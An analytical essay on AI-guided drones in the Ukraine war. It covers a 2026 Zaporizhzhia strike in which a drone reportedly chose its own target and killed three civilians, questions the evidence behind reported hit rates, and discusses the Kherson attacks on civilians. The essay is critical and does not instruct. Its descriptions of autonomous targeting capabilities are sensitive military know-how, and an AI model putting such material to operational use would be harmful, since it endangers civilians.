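On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that station. According to Ukrainian experts and officers, they left it to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer the attack would be the first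 documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the half-dozen that flew together sent no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the fatal drone was unencrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said showed which objects it had learned to attack.

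The missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The minicomputer could have been there only for navigation. The evidence of target selection is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the module was, so the Ukrainian account is plausible and partly corroborated.

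If it is right, the deaths still don't show that the software misidentified anything. Local air defence officers say that Russia was aiming these test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. With better vision, the drone might have missed the wall and hit the propane. Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister. No deaths from those tests have been reported so far.

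### What a hit rate measures

| Kind of attack | Success rate | Who supplied the figure to CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheap FPV missions, flown by hand | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| Flown by hand by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | People in Ukrainian military organisations and companies |

In its headline comparison, CSIS uses a slightly higher figure of 10–20% for drones without such navigation and calls the improvement three- to fourfold, though its ranges are consistent with an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Some of the benefit therefore comes from letting ordinary soldiers fly like good pilots. They can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day.

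These figures count an attack as a success if the drone arrives within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of the marked point, so that it probably hits the tank or trench, though perhaps not in its weakest spot. They don't measure whether the pilot marked the right target. If the pilot marked an ambulance, believing it was an army truck, hitting it would count as a success. If pilots mark the wrong vehicle 5% of the time, raising the number of drones that arrive from 15 to 75 per 100 launches would leave the share of hits on wrong vehicles at 5%, but would raise the number of wrong vehicles hit from 0.75 to 3.75 per 100 launches.

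Guidance might make errors in marking targets more common. A pilot who flies by hand to the end sees the target more clearly as the drone approaches and can still turn away, but one who expects jamming has to commit from further off, often using cheap, low-resolution analogue video. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* recounts a Reuters interview in which a Ukrainian pilot credits the software with an otherwise impossible hit, about 20 kilometres away, on "what appeared to be" a Russian tank.

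The 70–80% figure is also weak evidence about how often drones reach their targets. CSIS reports that several interviewees agreed on it, but they may all have been repeating a number circulating in the industry. The companies sell guidance and the units want more of it, so both have a reason to favour a high figure. Nover mentions in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Bondar once advised Ukraine's government on defence and innovation. That probably explains her good access, and she is frank about the technology's limits, but she had no independent count to check the claims against.

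A drone's hit rate also depends on which attempts people count. In an invented example, a unit launches 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 of those hit. The maker can truthfully advertise a 75% hit rate, though only 45% of the drones the unit launched hit. The gap could be large in practice. A Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian team wrote in War on the Rocks that about a quarter of FPV drones had some technical fault, and that wind, rain, snow or fog kept them on the ground.

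One Ukrainian manufacturer was much less positive than CSIS's interviewees. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the company told journalists in May 2025, after almost two years of testing, that the technology was "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. Crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use it, the software had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. These problems are hard to reconcile with an average lock range of a kilometre, or with the claim that VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The account deserves some weight because a company has little reason to criticise its own product.

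The technology has spread since then. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that guidance became common on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that the fixed-wing drones began relentlessly hitting Russian supply convoys that spring. If so, the trouble with moving trucks has eased. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) repeats a Ukrainian brigade's claim that its Bumblebee drones can match a target against a stored database, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. LB.ua's interviewee is the communications director of The Fourth Law. Neither article gives a measured hit rate to replace CSIS's.

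### Lost locks and missing footage

The clearest public example of a lost lock is footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Nobody seems to have been hurt. Russian developers were having other problems with the Lancet's automatic lock at about that time, and Western experts questioned whether it could recognise objects reliably.

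It is hard to find well-documented cases of a guided drone killing the wrong people after its lock slipped or its pilot tried to call it off, but that isn't strong evidence that such cases are rare. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot's video stops too, so the unit may never learn what the drone hit unless another drone is watching. If the unit does learn of a mistake, it has little reason to publish it, while armies and manufacturers do release footage of successful strikes, such as burning tanks.

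An army could produce much better figures by recording every launch, including what the pilot meant to hit, whether the drone locked on, when the link failed, and what a second drone's camera showed afterwards. Ukraine may already have some of these records, because it increasingly requires drones to send data to shared battlefield software. Outsiders would still need access to a random sample of the records, including those of failed attacks.

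### Kherson

Russian drone pilots operating from the left bank of the Dnipro attacked civilians they could clearly see around the southern city of Kherson, on the right bank. *They are hunting us*, a May 2025 paper by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concludes that these attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity and that their main purpose was to spread terror. That conclusion is based on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews, according to Kyiv Independent's *UN commission says Kherson drone attacks amount to crimes against humanity*. JURIST's *UN investigators* reports that the attacks began in July 2024 and had killed roughly 150 civilians by the time the paper came out.

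In October 2025 the Commission's press release, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks*, reported the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river. Drones had hit homes, ambulances and fire crews, and thousands of people had fled. Often one drone made a hole in a roof and a second dropped an explosive through it. The Commission named the force responsible and identified drone units and commanders. It couldn't reach a conclusion on Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, because it had no access to occupied territory and Russia didn't answer its questions.

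Pilots make mistakes too, so the wider casualty figures don't show how many civilians were killed deliberately. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that short-range drones killed or injured 3,030 civilians across the country between February 2022 and April 2025. UN News (2025) reports that "in some instances" the operators appear to have attacked civilians on purpose. In July 2026, short-range drones killed at least 111 civilians near the front and wounded 710, the worst month on record, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

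Accuracy reduces mistakes, but it wouldn't have prevented the deliberate drone attacks on civilians at Kherson. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) describes high-resolution footage of these attacks, which some operators posted on Telegram. Better perception would have shown the pilots the people they were chasing more clearly. People who argue that accuracy brings restraint usually assume that soldiers kill civilians because they can't see well or are afraid, but these pilots were across a river, watching live video.

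The precision of drones made some of the crimes in Kherson practical. With artillery, it would be hard to drop a shell through a hole that another shell had just made, or to follow one ambulance down a street. But this doesn't show that accurate weapons cause cruelty. Russian forces could have shelled the city instead, and nobody knows how many people that would have killed.

Software could in principle block an attack on an ambulance, as Arkin's ethical governor would. But an army that sends pilots to attack ambulances would have to install that software itself, and the same software can be given a different list of what it may hit. The Ukrainian guidance kit ZIR includes civilian cars and minivans among the types of target it recognises, presumably because soldiers drive them, and its users decide how to use that ability.

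Removing the pilot would also leave investigators with less evidence. The Commission could draw on hundreds of videos partly because the drones were sending pictures back, which a drone without an antenna can't do. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the target list from the computer only because it was not encrypted, and CSIS recommends encryption to protect Ukraine's own software from copying.

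### The same tracker on a front line and in a town

When a drone loses its lock on an empty stretch of front line, the attacker usually loses only the drone. The objects near a tank there are mostly other military vehicles, wrecks and mud, whereas in a town they include parked cars, bus stops and homes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software loses its lock in 50 of 1,000 attacks in each place. If one of those 50 stray drones hits a civilian at the front and 20 of them do in the town, the same error rate harms 20 times as many civilians in the town.

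The scene also changes faster in a town. In the 36 seconds the drone takes to cover its last kilometre, a person can walk about 50 metres, enough to come out of a shop and reach a marked truck. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away, but a tracker that only follows the truck cannot account for the person. The pilot is also more likely to mark the wrong target in the first place, since CSIS notes that dense towns confuse trained operators as well as algorithms.

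Kramer mentions experts who think the law should one day require AI in weapons, because a shell falls regardless of what is underneath it. That is a good argument for software that looks for bystanders and can break off an attack, but not for a simple tracker, which checks only that it is still following the same object.

In a town, a guided drone may be safer for people nearby than a series of hand-flown ones, provided that the army would attack the target in any case and the pilot has identified it correctly. CSIS reports that a unit can often achieve with one or two guided drones what used to take eight or nine. Many of the extra drones came down away from the target, some with live explosives on board, and in a town they could hit a roof or a playground.

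The law also protects some people on the front line, including medics, wounded soldiers lying in the open, and soldiers who surrender to drones. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS saw no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. A pilot who sees raised hands on the screen can steer the drone away, but once jamming has cut the link, a drone locked on to that soldier will continue its attack.
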